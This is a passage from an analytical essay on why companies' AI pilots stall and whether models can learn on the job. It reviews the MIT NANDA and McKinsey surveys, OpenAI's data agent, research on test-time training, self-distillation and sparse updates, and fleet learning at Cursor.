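The 95% is every organization outside the bottom right cell. Out of 100 organizations, 40 never looked into a task-specific tool, 40 looked but ran no pilot, 15 ran a pilot that had not succeeded, and 5 succeeded. In *MIT report*, Estrada (2025) told Fortune's readers that 95% of companies' pilots were failing. Three days later, in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, Kahn (2025) described sharp falls in the shares of many technology companies. The podcaster Robert Wiblin later pointed out that a quarter of the companies that ran a pilot had reported success. Challapally and colleagues contributed to the confusion, because they also wrote in their summary that just 5% of pilots were producing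 millions in value.

The researchers define success in more than one way. In the notes to these estimates, a task-specific tool succeeded if users or executives had remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. The definition in the appendix requires deployment beyond the pilot with measurable targets, and the summary emphasizes measurable profit. A tool that saved every lawyer in a firm an hour a day could meet the first definition without meeting the last. BigDATAwire objected that the researchers barely explained how they had calculated the 95%, and that they counted pilots with some benefit but no lasting gain in profit as failures. Wiblin called the standard extremely high. Its wording is demanding, but a user's remark was enough to meet it, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

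The time limit probably lowered the success rate. Penn (2025), in *Why 95% of People Calling the MIT AI Study a Failure*, stressed that the researchers observed projects for only six months. The researchers concede that this may be too short. They also found that large companies took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full implementation, so many of those companies' projects would still have been under way after six months.

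Critics also doubted the sample. The business writer Tim Sanders complained that readers can't tell how senior the interviewees were or whether they had seen their companies' accounts. The software engineer Sean Goedecke noted that perhaps only a handful of the 52 interviews had produced specific data. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) called the data too messy to support the conclusions. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that companies willing to talk may differ from the rest, and that they took their percentages from interviews, not company records. The percentages are also inconsistent. They write that about 67% of pilots run with an outside partner reached deployment, compared with about 33% of internal projects. Any mixture of the two would give an overall rate of at least 33%, but the table implies 25%.

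Goedecke added that about 95% of hard corporate IT projects fail anyway. The researchers did not compare AI projects with ordinary software projects, so their study can't confirm this or show that AI projects fail unusually often.

### Whether forgetting was the cause

The researchers asked executives and users how often they met each of five barriers to expanding a pilot. The most common was unwillingness to adopt new tools, followed by concern about the quality of the model's output. The others were poor user experience, lack of executive support and difficult change management. None of the five is about learning, but Challapally and colleagues argue that users resist tools because the tools don't adapt.

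Their direct evidence comes from a second question, about what kept AI out of a company's most important work. The answers they list are that the tool doesn't learn from feedback, needs too much context each time, can't be customized, and breaks in unusual cases without adapting. The list omits price, security and missing data, so it can't show that learning matters more than those factors. The researchers also prompted users on the subject with a scripted interview question about whether their tools adapted over time or felt static. Elsewhere, the researchers call organizational design the dominant barrier.

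The researchers also had a stake in the answer. Sanders noted that Project NANDA works on what comes after chatbots, and the researchers name NANDA among the memory frameworks they expect to determine which vendors succeed.

Failure to learn from feedback does not easily explain why companies adopted general chatbots more often than task-specific tools. ChatGPT's memory was still rudimentary in early 2025, yet organizations were eight times as likely to have implemented a general chatbot as a task-specific tool. One lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool, but she kept going back to ChatGPT because she could steer it in conversation. Both tools were forgetful, so forgetting can't explain her preference. But she didn't use ChatGPT for sensitive contracts, because it lost track of clients' preferences and repeated mistakes she had already corrected.

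Other users made a similar distinction when asked whether they would give a task to an AI or a junior colleague. For quick tasks, 70% chose the AI, but 90% chose the person for complex projects. Challapally and colleagues conclude that the difference is due to memory and learning, not intelligence. But projects that last for weeks and involve clients also require reliability and someone to take responsibility, and the question doesn't distinguish these from memory.

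Many people who used AI at work in early 2025 said that it repeated mistakes after being corrected, and about two-thirds of executives wanted systems that learn from feedback. These responses support Patel's description of the problem, but they don't establish that the problem was the main reason projects stalled.

### Individual gains and flat profits

McKinsey's annual survey is much larger. In 2025, 39% of respondents said AI had affected their organization's operating profit (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) put the share at 37%, based on 1,719 people who answered in May and June 2026. The share who attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its value significant stayed at about 6%. Over the same year, the share of organizations expanding AI across the business rose from 38% to 44%. Eighty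 percent of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive.

Models improved a great deal that year. If their general competence were the main limit on profits, as Greenblatt's view might suggest, more companies should have begun to see an effect. Failure to learn could explain why they didn't, since products in mid-2026 still relied on notes, but so could slow reorganization. The measure is also crude, because a company whose gain from AI grew from 1% of profit to 4% would give the same answers in both years.

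Tinkoff and colleagues favour reorganization. Nearly three-quarters of the most successful companies had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, compared with a quarter of the others. Co-author Tara Balakrishnan wrote that the limiting factor is increasingly an organization's ability to absorb change. ITPro's *McKinsey says AI is finally paying off for enterprises* reports that Accenture similarly found that changes to companies' processes lag behind their use of AI. Both firms sell advice on reorganizing companies, much as NANDA promotes memory frameworks. The successful group in McKinsey's survey had only 92 respondents, and a company already profiting from AI has more reason to redesign its work around it.

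Employers also overestimated how many jobs AI would replace. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected it to shrink their workforce within a year. In 2026, only 14% said it had, though 39% expected it to in the year ahead. This is roughly what Patel would predict if AI can do many tasks but few whole jobs, though companies' slowness to reorganize could also explain the missed forecasts.

### Fitting an agent to one company

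*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) shows in more detail what a model lacks when it starts work at a company. It describes a tool that answers employees' questions by finding the right tables and writing database queries. OpenAI had about 70,000 datasets, many of them nearly alike. Some tables included logged-out users and others didn't, so a well-written query on the wrong table gave a wrong answer.

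The engineers supplied six layers of context:

1. The structure of each table and the queries people had run on it.
2. Descriptions written by staff who knew the data.
3. Explanations that a coding model drew from the programs that produced each table.
4. Company documents and messages, including the agreed definitions of important measures.
5. Saved corrections.
6. Live checks of the database.

Only the fifth layer depends on feedback. Xu and colleagues reserve it for corrections that matter but are hard to infer from the other layers. In one case, the agent couldn't pick out the data for a particular experiment until someone told it the exact text to look for. The agent offers to save corrections like this for one user or for everyone.

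A saved note can make the agent much faster. Xu and colleagues show it trying to count the daily users of an image tool. It was still working after 22 minutes and 41 seconds without memory, but took 1 minute and 22 seconds with memory because it could find the right tables. This is a single example, presumably chosen to show the feature at its best. The agent also has saved instructions for recurring work such as weekly business reports.

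People did much of the adapting. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's AI data agent, built by two engineers, now serves 4,000 employees*, the team introduced the agent one department at a time and selected the memory and context for each. The engineers also wrote test questions with known answers, because an agent that keeps changing can get worse without anyone noticing. In *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark* (Kerner, 2026), an OpenAI manager said that a year earlier, a very small share of the company's data questions were answered without someone stepping in.

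Two engineers is a small team for an agent with 4,000 users. But OpenAI has unusually skilled staff, and the same approach may work less well in a company where nobody has documented the data. OpenAI began selling a version of the agent in September 2026, without publishing a measure of its accuracy. OpenAI's *Put data to work* explains that this version relies on the customer's own business terms and metric definitions.

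At least one customer found OpenAI's agents too inaccurate to use more widely, according to *OpenAI Is Building 'Athena' to Stop Its Agents Guessing at Business Numbers* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information and The Decoder. OpenAI is reportedly responding with a data platform code-named Athena. It would be a semantic layer, a shared set of definitions between a company's raw data and the software that uses it. A company would define "revenue" or "active customers" once, and every agent would then use that definition.

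Athena would make agents less dependent on learning from corrections by giving them the right definition before they make the mistake. Companies that sell semantic layers report large benefits. AtScale (2026) found that leading models answered fewer than four in ten business queries correctly without a semantic layer, and about twice as many with one. Coginiti's *Better Models Make Semantic Context Matter More* (2026) cites more independent evidence from a Berkeley and Stanford paper, which found that general coding agents now outperform specialized data agents, and that more than 60% of the remaining failures come from the meaning of the data or the agent's environment rather than weak analysis.

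### Telling the explanations apart

If a company is held back by its AI tools' failure to learn from feedback, we would expect the tools to repeat mistakes that someone has already corrected, and their work to be no better after six months than in the first week. Each rival explanation predicts different results.

| Explanation | Pattern that would set it apart |
|---|---|
| Missing access to data | Accuracy jumps on the day the company connects the data, before anyone corrects the tool |
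| Unreliability | The tool makes different errors each time it repeats a task, even with the correction in its context window, and a better model makes fewer with the same notes |
| Security | Projects stop before anyone has used the tool, mostly where data is sensitive, and restart when its permissions or the contract change |
| Unwritten knowledge | Most errors disappear once someone interviews the staff and writes down the answers |
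| Slow reorganization | Employees gain but the company doesn't, and companies that change their procedures gain from the same tools |

OpenAI's engineers could connect the agent to all the company's data, but they still had to explain what the data meant. Collate's *AI for data needs a context layer* also concludes that access alone is not enough, based on an example in which accuracy changed by less than one point. However, Collate sells software for organizing data, and access may matter more in a company whose old systems don't connect to one another.

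Unreliability is hard to rule out. Concern about output quality was the second most frequent barrier in the NANDA interviews, and a customer who finds an agent inaccurate may not know whether it misunderstood a definition or made a careless mistake. The Berkeley and Stanford result suggests that, at least in data analysis, most of the errors that remain as models improve are failures of context. The most useful evidence would be a record of which errors recurred after someone corrected them, but few companies publish one. Controlled tests can provide some of this evidence by giving agents a series of related tasks with feedback.

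Security can stop a project whether or not the tool learns. One buyer told Challapally and colleagues that he couldn't risk mixing client data with someone else's model, whatever the vendor promised. Better learning might worsen this problem, since customers may worry about a vendor that pools what its model learns from all of them. Gartner, a research firm, predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of projects using AI agents by the end of 2027. PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption* reports that Gartner expected the causes to be rising costs, unclear business value and weak risk controls.

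Unwritten knowledge overlaps most with failure to learn, because people usually acquire it by working somewhere for a while. A reader of the newsletter willdepue, who talks to companies trying to adopt Claude, commented that these companies can hardly describe their own workflows. This is one person's impression, but it fits what OpenAI's engineers had to do. A model that never learned would be good enough if a company could write everything down once, but someone has to keep updating the written version if the knowledge keeps changing. One executive in the NANDA study said that his company's process changed every quarter, and that the company would go back to spreadsheets without a tool that could adapt.

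Slow reorganization best explains the McKinsey figures, but it may partly result from models' failure to learn from feedback. A company doesn't redesign its work for each new employee, because the employee learns how things are done there. A model that could learn this way would require less reorganization, so Patel could reasonably count some of the delay as evidence for his view. Still, the companies that succeeded by redesigning their work did not have to wait for such a model.

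Cost also limits companies' use of AI, though it seems to affect mainly those that already use it heavily. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had restricted their use of AI, and the share was highest in technology, at 25%. The most successful companies were three times as likely as others to say cost had limited their use of coding agents.

### Why software moved first

Software companies adopted agents quickly even though the models didn't learn from each customer. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 31% of respondents in technology said their organizations were expanding the use of agents in software engineering, compared with 10% across all industries. Nearly a third of all respondents said their organizations had decided not to buy some software because they could build it themselves with coding agents.

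A coding agent can read most of what it needs because the program, much of its documentation and a history of past changes are in text files. Automated tests show whether a change works. Collate argues that AI succeeded in programming because engineers had spent a decade building this context. Software therefore shows that AI can be adopted quickly without lasting changes to a model's weights, at least where people have already written down most of the relevant knowledge. Programmers are also unusually willing to try new tools, which may explain some of the fast adoption.

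Companies adopted AI quickly in software engineering, but only about a third of respondents whose organizations used it there reported lower costs, compared with 41% for supply chain management. Companies may be using the agents to build more software instead of spending less on it.

Outside software, the NANDA interviews suggest a similar division. Tools succeeded at summarizing and routing calls, processing contracts and forms, and writing repetitive code. They struggled with work that depended on complicated internal rules or a company's own rules of thumb. Some companies saved between $2 million and $10 million a year by ending contracts with outside firms that handled customer service and documents. Companies usually have to standardize work before outsourcing it so that outsiders can do it, which also makes it suitable for a model that starts every session with no memory of earlier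 ones.

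## 2024 to 2026: Writing experience into the weights

Companies mostly make up for a model's failure to learn by writing things down for it. Since 2024, several research groups have tried the more direct approach of training the weights on what the model has just read or done. Some of their methods teach a model new facts and skills with much less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. But the largest model in these experiments had 14 billion parameters, and the longest sequences of lessons covered a few skills or a thousand facts rather than months of work.

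### Training while reading

Test-time training changes some of a model's weights while it is in use. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, replaced attention with layers that each contain a small model of their own. This inner model, with weights W, takes a training step on the text as it arrives:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓ(Wₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Here xₜ is the current token and η sets the step size. The loss ℓ measures how badly the inner model predicts one part of the token's information from another. A KV cache grows with every token, but W stays the same size, so the layer has to compress what it reads. In networks of up to 1.3 billion parameters, predictions kept improving as the text got longer, while the predictions of Mamba, a rival design with a fixed-size memory, stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens.

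Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, applied the idea to ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from two to seven examples. For each puzzle, they hid one example at a time and trained the model to predict it from the others. They rotated, flipped and recoloured the grids to make up to 250 practice items. They trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the frozen model. On a sample of 80 puzzles, this raised a one-billion-parameter model's score from 5% to 29%, and an eight-billion-parameter model reached 53% on the full public set. A single adapter shared by all the puzzles solved about a quarter fewer than separate adapters did, which is a bad sign for a learner that has to store everything in the same weights. On a different set of reasoning tasks, however,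 sharing an adapter improved the results.

A year later, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, trained the network's ordinary weights in this way. Their model reads 1,000 tokens, takes a training step to predict them better, and moves on to the next 1,000. Attention covers only the most recent 8,000 tokens, so the model can retain anything older only in its weights. The steps change one set of weights in the last quarter of the layers, while a second set beside it stays fixed to preserve what the model learned in pretraining. The researchers also changed pretraining to look for weights that predict text well after such steps, rather than before them.

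A version with 3 billion parameters predicted the text of books slightly better than a model of the same size with full attention, at lengths up to 128,000 tokens. It processed the longest texts 2.7 times as fast, but training on texts of 8,000 tokens took 3.4 times as long as usual.

The new model was very bad at recalling exact details. When the researchers hid a passkey in 128,000 tokens of text, it found the passkey 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the model with full attention. The new model's attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens, which make up 6% of the text, so it apparently found the passkey only when it was in those tokens. In the finance office, such a model might pick up the general style of the reports but lose a figure the manager mentioned in March, so it would still need notes.

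All three methods discard the changes when the text or puzzle ends, so forgetting old abilities is hardly a problem, but they don't provide long-term memory.

### Models that write their own lessons

Lasting changes need suitable training material, and a raw document turns out to be poor material. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, had a seven-billion-parameter model read a short passage and write down its implications. They then fine-tuned the model on what it had written and asked it questions without showing it the passage. These are the average scores:

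| Training material | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own implications | 39.7% |
| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's implications, after it had practised writing them | 47.0% |

The practice in the last row used reinforcement learning. For each passage, the model wrote five versions of a lesson, the researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each, and the model learned to imitate the version whose copy scored best. After two rounds with 50 passages each, the model's lessons were slightly better than those of the much larger GPT-4.1. They also worked when the researchers trained one copy on 200 passages together, though with a lower score of 43.8%.

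Each trial took 30 to 45 seconds, because the researchers had to fine-tune and test a whole model to score one piece of text. Two rounds make 500 trials, or roughly four to six hours if run one after another. That is a modest amount of computing for a small model, and the company would need it only while the model learned to write lessons. A bigger obstacle is that every passage came with questions and known answers, which a manager's remark about refunds would lack. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own test questions while it still has the passage in its context window.

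They also tried updating one model on a stream of passages. Its accuracy on the earlier passages declined gradually but never collapsed. They did nothing to prevent forgetting, so the result is a baseline for other methods to beat.

### Limiting which weights change

One way to beat it is to change far fewer weights. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a table of a million memory slots. Each token looks up only a few dozen slots at a time. Updating every slot that a new fact touches still causes forgetting, because some of those slots also help with grammar or general knowledge. The researchers, most of them at Meta, therefore scored each slot with a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

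score(i) = [c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)] × ln[(N + 1) / (n(i) + 1)]

c(i) is the number of times the new material uses slot i, N is the number of batches of ordinary text kept for comparison, and n(i) is the number of those batches that use the slot. If N is 1,000, a slot that receives 1% of the new material's lookups but appears in all 1,000 batches scores 0.01 × ln(1) = 0, so training does not update it. A slot that receives 0.1% of the lookups but appears in nine batches scores 0.001 × ln(100.1), or about 0.005, so training may update it.

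The model learned 1,000 facts one at a time, from 64 paraphrases of each, and each step changed only the 500 highest-scoring slots. Its score on a separate set of factual questions fell by 11%. Full fine-tuning lowered that score by 89% and training an adapter lowered it by 71%, and neither taught the new facts any better. Part of the gap came from the choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, but the sparse method still caused less forgetting when all three methods used the same optimiser. A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), added memory layers to pretrained models and again found little forgetting.

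This experiment is closer than most to an employee's situation, since Lin and colleagues had in mind a model that learns a preference from a single message. But they tested only facts, which they acknowledge a company can already handle by storing documents and searching them. They left the more important question, whether sparse updates can teach a skill such as programming, for later work.

Google's *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes updating different weights at different rates. It compares today's models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who remember their lives before the illness but cannot form lasting new memories. Attention responds to every token, while most of the other weights never change after training. The paper's model, Hope, has groups of weights that update at rates between these extremes. Some update often and hold information briefly,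 and others update rarely and hold it for longer. If a fast group loses something, the model can recover part of it from a slower one.

The researchers tested Hope on learning new languages, new categories and the contents of new documents, and they call the results promising. In *Introducing Nested Learning*, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) wrote that the approach was meant to mitigate "or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting, which is a goal, not a finding. Hope also leaves out half of the biology that inspired it, the later stage in which the brain replays memories during sleep. The paper covers only the strengthening of memories soon after an experience.

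### Self-distillation

Self-distillation comes closer to supplying that later stage. It relies on in-context learning, since a model often does a task better with a correction or a worked example in its context window. One model acts as both teacher and student, with the same or nearly the same weights in each role. The teacher is given the session, and the student is given only the original request. Training adjusts the student until its predictions match the teacher's. If this works, the company can delete the session and keep what the model learned from it.

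Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, start from this loss:

L(θ) = KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π(·|x, c)) = E[ln π_θ(y|x) − ln π(y|x, c)]

Here x is the request, c is the extra material that only the teacher has, and y is an answer the student writes. π_θ(y|x) is the probability of that answer under the student, and π(y|x, c) is its probability under the teacher. E is the average over the student's answers. The loss is the KL divergence between student and teacher, and training adjusts the student while holding the teacher fixed.

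Suppose the student is drafting the finance report and has written "Refunds are". Suppose also that only two words can come next, which keeps the arithmetic short. The teacher has the manager's correction in its context window.

| Next word | Student | Teacher | ln(teacher ÷ student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| included | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.08 |
| separate | 0.20 | 0.90 | +1.50 |

The loss at this point is 0.80 × 2.08 − 0.20 × 1.50 = 1.36. One gradient step of size 1 on the two words' raw scores (which the network converts into probabilities) cuts the student's probability of "included" from 80% to 56%. Where the correction makes no difference, the teacher and student agree, so the logarithm is zero and the student does not change.

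Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, show the same thing in a real model with 8 billion parameters. They asked it for a program that returns all the numbers from 1 to n, then told it "Don't include n." With that feedback in the context window, the probabilities the model assigned to its first answer changed almost only at the few tokens that set the end of the range, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would have given the whole program a single score.

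### Why it needs no outside reward

The last column of the table does the job of a reward. Shenfeld and colleagues derive this from a standard form of reinforcement learning, which seeks high rewards r but charges a penalty, β, for moving away from the current model πₖ. The best new model π* then gives each answer a probability proportional to πₖ(y|x) × exp(r/β). Solving for the reward gives:

r = β[ln π*(y|x) − ln πₖ(y|x)] + constant

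Nobody knows π* in advance, so the researchers assume that the current model, when shown a good example, behaves roughly as π* would. They can then use this model as the teacher in place of π* and compute the reward from the model's own probabilities, without a test suite or human ratings. Someone still has to supply the example or correction, and the model has to understand it.

The researchers checked the assumption on a test in which a model must choose the right software command. The model got 42% right alone and 100% with an example in its context window. The example contained a correct response, which makes the perfect score less impressive, but the reasoning was also valid in all 50 cases the researchers read. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was also about half that of a conventionally fine-tuned model. Earlier work had linked smaller shifts to less forgetting.

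### Gains, forgetting and cost

These results are for a model with 7 billion parameters. "Old abilities" is the model's average score on six general tests, which was 65.5% before any of this training.

| New task | Before | Fine-tuning: new task | Fine-tuning: old abilities | Self-distillation: new task | Self-distillation: old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 53.4 | 70.2 | 64.5 |
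| Choosing software commands | 42.9 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 70.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 60.2 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

The model also learned all three tasks in turn and stayed good at the earlier ones, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning it lost each skill when it moved on to the next.

Self-distillation also taught facts well. The researchers trained the model on encyclopedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which it could not have seen before. It then answered 89% of questions with every detail correct, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning and 91% for a system that was always given the right article. On questions that used the facts indirectly, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid, it scored 98%, compared with 80% after fine-tuning. But the teacher had to be given worked answers as well as the articles. With the articles alone, the student's score fell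 from 89% to 75%.

This took about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and four times as long, because the student has to write answers during training. Each experiment ran on a single chip. The experiments used far more material than a manager provides. The medical task had about 20,000 examples, and the model went through its training data more than once.

Hübotter and colleagues used error messages instead of examples. Their eight-billion-parameter model's score on a set of programming problems rose from 27.9% to 48.8%, while a strong version of RLVR reached 41.2%. Its average on other tests fell from 43.5 to 42.4, a slightly smaller drop than with RLVR.

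They also let the model train on one problem at a time, which is more like learning on the job. On nine very hard problems, with up to 2,750 attempts at each, it found a solution in 53% of runs. Retrying with unchanged weights succeeded in 42%. Keeping the error messages in the context window succeeded in 36%, perhaps because the window filled up after about 1,000 attempts and the oldest messages were dropped. So the weights can hold useful experience that no longer fits in the window. But the model received a precise error message each time, and people at work don't get feedback that often from a manager.

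### When the student has already gone wrong

The teacher usually scores the student's draft word by word instead of writing a better one, and at each word it has to continue from what the student has already written. Suppose the student began "Sales, net of refunds, were". Almost any sensible continuation gives the combined figure, whatever the manager said. If the student gives that figure a probability of 0.99 and the teacher gives it 0.97, the logarithm in the last column is only −0.02. The rest of a bad sentence therefore gets little penalty, and the only large penalty falls on the word where the draft first went wrong. The usual calculation makes this worse, because it ignores the effect of an early word on later ones.

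Hübotter and colleagues tested the effect of adding the student's failed program to the teacher's prompt, alongside the error message and any successful attempt. With the failed program included, 30% of the teacher's new programs produced the same output as the failed one, compared with 10% without it. Students solved 44.5% of the problems when their teacher's prompt included the failed program and 48.3% when it didn't.

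Errors can also compound across updates. If the teacher always has the student's latest weights, a small random shift in one changes the other, and training eventually breaks down. Both groups avoid this by giving the teacher a slow-moving average of the student's weights. That keeps training stable, but a model that follows a mistaken correction will still learn the mistake.

The student can also pick up habits that make sense only for the teacher, such as beginning an answer with "Based on the text" when it has been given no text. Shenfeld and colleagues prevent this by ignoring the first few words of each answer during training, which they admit is a makeshift fix. They also had trouble teaching a model to work very differently, such as by reasoning at length before answering.

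### Practising in a simulated office

Patel's version of dreaming, in which a model builds practice tasks from its day's work, would go further than any of these methods. After a day on the finance report, the model might simulate the company's accounts and the manager, draft hundreds of reports, score them and train on the best. One real correction would then support a lot of practice. EfficientZero became sample-efficient in roughly this way.

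Nobody has shown that a language model can learn office work by practicing in a simulation it has learned. Dreamer 4 learned to simulate Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, more than a year of full-time work, and the game's rules stayed the same. A simulated manager would reflect only what the model had already learned about the real one. If the simulated manager accepted combined figures at the end of a quarter but the real one objected to them, hundreds of practice reports would strengthen the model's error.

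The scoring is just as hard. The grader in Karpathy's story gave full marks to "dhdhdhdh" even in mathematics, where right answers exist. Zweiger and colleagues successfully had a model write its own lessons, but they scored the lessons with questions that people had written. A simulated office would be most believable if its results were regularly checked against the real one, for example by seeing whether the manager made corrections less often.

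### Is scale all that is missing?

The idea of a continual learning overhang is that methods like these already work, and that a leading lab could soon have continual learning if it scaled them up. The best evidence for this is self-distillation, because its gains grow with model size. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than fine-tuning at 3 billion parameters, but four points better at 7 billion and seven points better at 14 billion. Hübotter and colleagues also found larger gains in larger models. This is because a model that learns better in context makes a better teacher, and the leading models of late 2026 learn in context far better than any of these models.

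Scale helps less with the other difficulties. Making a model bigger doesn't supply missing feedback. The test-time training results suggest that compressing a long text into a fixed set of weights loses exact details, and that full attention kept them only because it stored everything. Bigger models also didn't always learn better, since models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters did equally well after test-time training on ARC puzzles.

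The thesis also depends on small losses staying small. Self-distillation lowered the chemistry model's score on its old abilities by one point. If every weekly update did the same and the losses simply added up, 26 updates would take the score from 65.5 to 39.5. The losses may well not add up, and they showed no sign of doing so in the model that learned three tasks in turn. But three is a short sequence, and Shenfeld and colleagues say that some forgetting remains. A test with hundreds of small updates to one large model would be much more informative than another gain on a single task.

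Sutton, whose Oak Lab wants agents with no separate training phase, is more confident that forgetting can be solved, but he does not expect scaling up language models to solve it. He relies on the ideas behind continual backpropagation, which scores units to decide which to reset. A similar score could in principle identify the most useful units and protect them. This is a reasonable research plan, but the best evidence so far of reduced forgetting in language models comes from sparse updates and from training on the model's own answers, and neither method eliminates forgetting completely.

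Nobody has publicly shown a frontier model that learns from months of one person's corrections by updating its weights, improves at the job and keeps its other abilities. No lab is known to ship a model that updates its weights separately for each user. Some companies sell fine-tuning, but the customer has to collect the data and request each round of training. Labs may have unpublished results, so this is stronger evidence about products than about what is possible.

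Cost is one likely reason. In a 760-million-parameter version of Tandon and colleagues' model, 88 million of the weights, or about 12%, change during use. At the same ratio, a 70-billion-parameter model would need to store about 16 GB of weights for each user. That is far less than the 4.1 TB that Llama 3 70B would need to cache six months of conversation, but ten times what it would need to cache the manager's 26 corrections. An adapter can be much smaller. Either way, the lab would have to load the right weights for each user and check that millions of slightly different models were all still safe and competent. A lab that updates one shared model has to make those checks only once per version.

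## 2025 to 2026: Learning pooled across many copies

A company can avoid keeping separate weights for every user by training one shared model on what all its users do. In fleet learning, the developer collects records of work from many copies of a model running at once, trains the shared model on them and replaces every copy with the new version. No single copy has to learn much from its own experience. Fleet learning makes up for low sample efficiency by supplying more data, so it works best when many copies are practising the same thing.

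### Patel's automated firm

Patel doubts that present models can learn on the job, but he expects pooled learning to give future AI systems a huge advantage over people. In his January 2025 essay, *What fully automated firms will look like*, he imagines a company staffed entirely by AGIs. A central model, which he calls "mega-Sundar" after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sends out specialised copies of itself to write code, negotiate and answer customers, then reabsorbs what they have learned. Mega-Sundar could learn from every customer conversation and engineering decision, whereas a human chief executive sees only filtered reports.

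Patel compares this with Tesla's driving software, which can learn from the records of millions of drivers. He expects automated firms to use better methods than averaging weight updates, such as exchanging summaries or making precise edits to the weights. He was only 25% sure that the essay roughly described how such firms would work. The essay also assumes AGI from the start, so it describes what pooling could do once AI can learn as people do and doesn't explain how pooling would help AI gain that ability.

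In December 2025, Patel passed on Beren Millidge's suggestion that agents might do jobs and bring their lessons back to a "hive mind" model, which would distil them in batches. In a later essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel sketches how this might look by the end of 2027. An agent would work alongside someone for a week. If it got a thumbs up, the base model would distil what the agent had learned, and every other user would benefit. Patel thinks that by then models will improve mainly through such experience, and less through training before release.

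### A million attempts

Suppose a model needs a million attempts to learn a skill, and each copy makes ten attempts a day. One copy would need 100,000 days, or about 274 years. If 100,000 copies pooled their records, they would have a million attempts to learn from after one day.

The learning would probably take longer than a day, because copies that work at the same time all have the same weights. Suppose the model has to learn the skill in 200 rounds, each building on the last, and each round takes five hours, as at Cursor. The fleet would then need about 42 days, which is still far less than 274 years, but adding more copies wouldn't speed it up.

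A commenter on Patel's December essay made a similar argument. A group of AI agents might need 1,000 times as much data as a person to get good at something, but could still learn it faster if tens of thousands of copies were collecting data. With 10,000 copies, each collecting data at a person's pace, the group would need a tenth of the time a person does. The commenter made an exception for skills such as winning a war, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

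If the 100,000 copies each work for a different company, and each company needs a different skill, only ten of the fleet's million daily records are about any one company's skill. Each skill then takes 274 years to learn again. Even a company with 100 copies of its own would need 1,000 days, and by then the work might have changed.

Most jobs fall in between. Suppose 99% of the attempts teach things that all finance offices have in common, such as how to read accounts, and the other 1% teach one company's habits. The fleet would learn the common part in about a day, but the 10,000 attempts needed to learn the company's habits would still take a single copy 1,000 days. Pooling would shorten this only if it also taught the model to pick up new habits from far fewer attempts. That could happen, because working at many companies is practice at adapting to unfamiliar ones. The best-documented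 cases of fleet learning don't test this.

### Code suggestions and coding agents

Cursor's Tab model is a clear success for fleet learning. It predicts what a programmer will do next and shows a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025). They explain its training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

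0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. Training therefore teaches the model to show nothing when the chance is below 25%.

This kind of training needs data from the current version of the model, because it calculates how to improve the version that made the suggestions. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data on it, which at 400 million requests a day means 25 million to 33 million requests per round. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative to the old model, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Nearly all the benefit came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions, which is a narrow improvement from so much feedback.

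Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does longer and more varied work but still has a narrow purpose. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says the company cares about only one task, software engineering inside Cursor. When Cursor compared versions of Composer on live users, Jackson and colleagues found that training on users' reactions made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code. The training also cut dissatisfied replies by 3.13% and response delays by 10.3%. These gains are modest but could add up over many rounds.

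Cursor also still relies on simulated practice. *Composer 2.5*, its May 2026 announcement of the next model, attributes the improvement to more training, more complex practice environments and new learning methods. Experience from users is not yet the main source of progress, though Patel expects it to be by the end of 2027.

### Cars and robots

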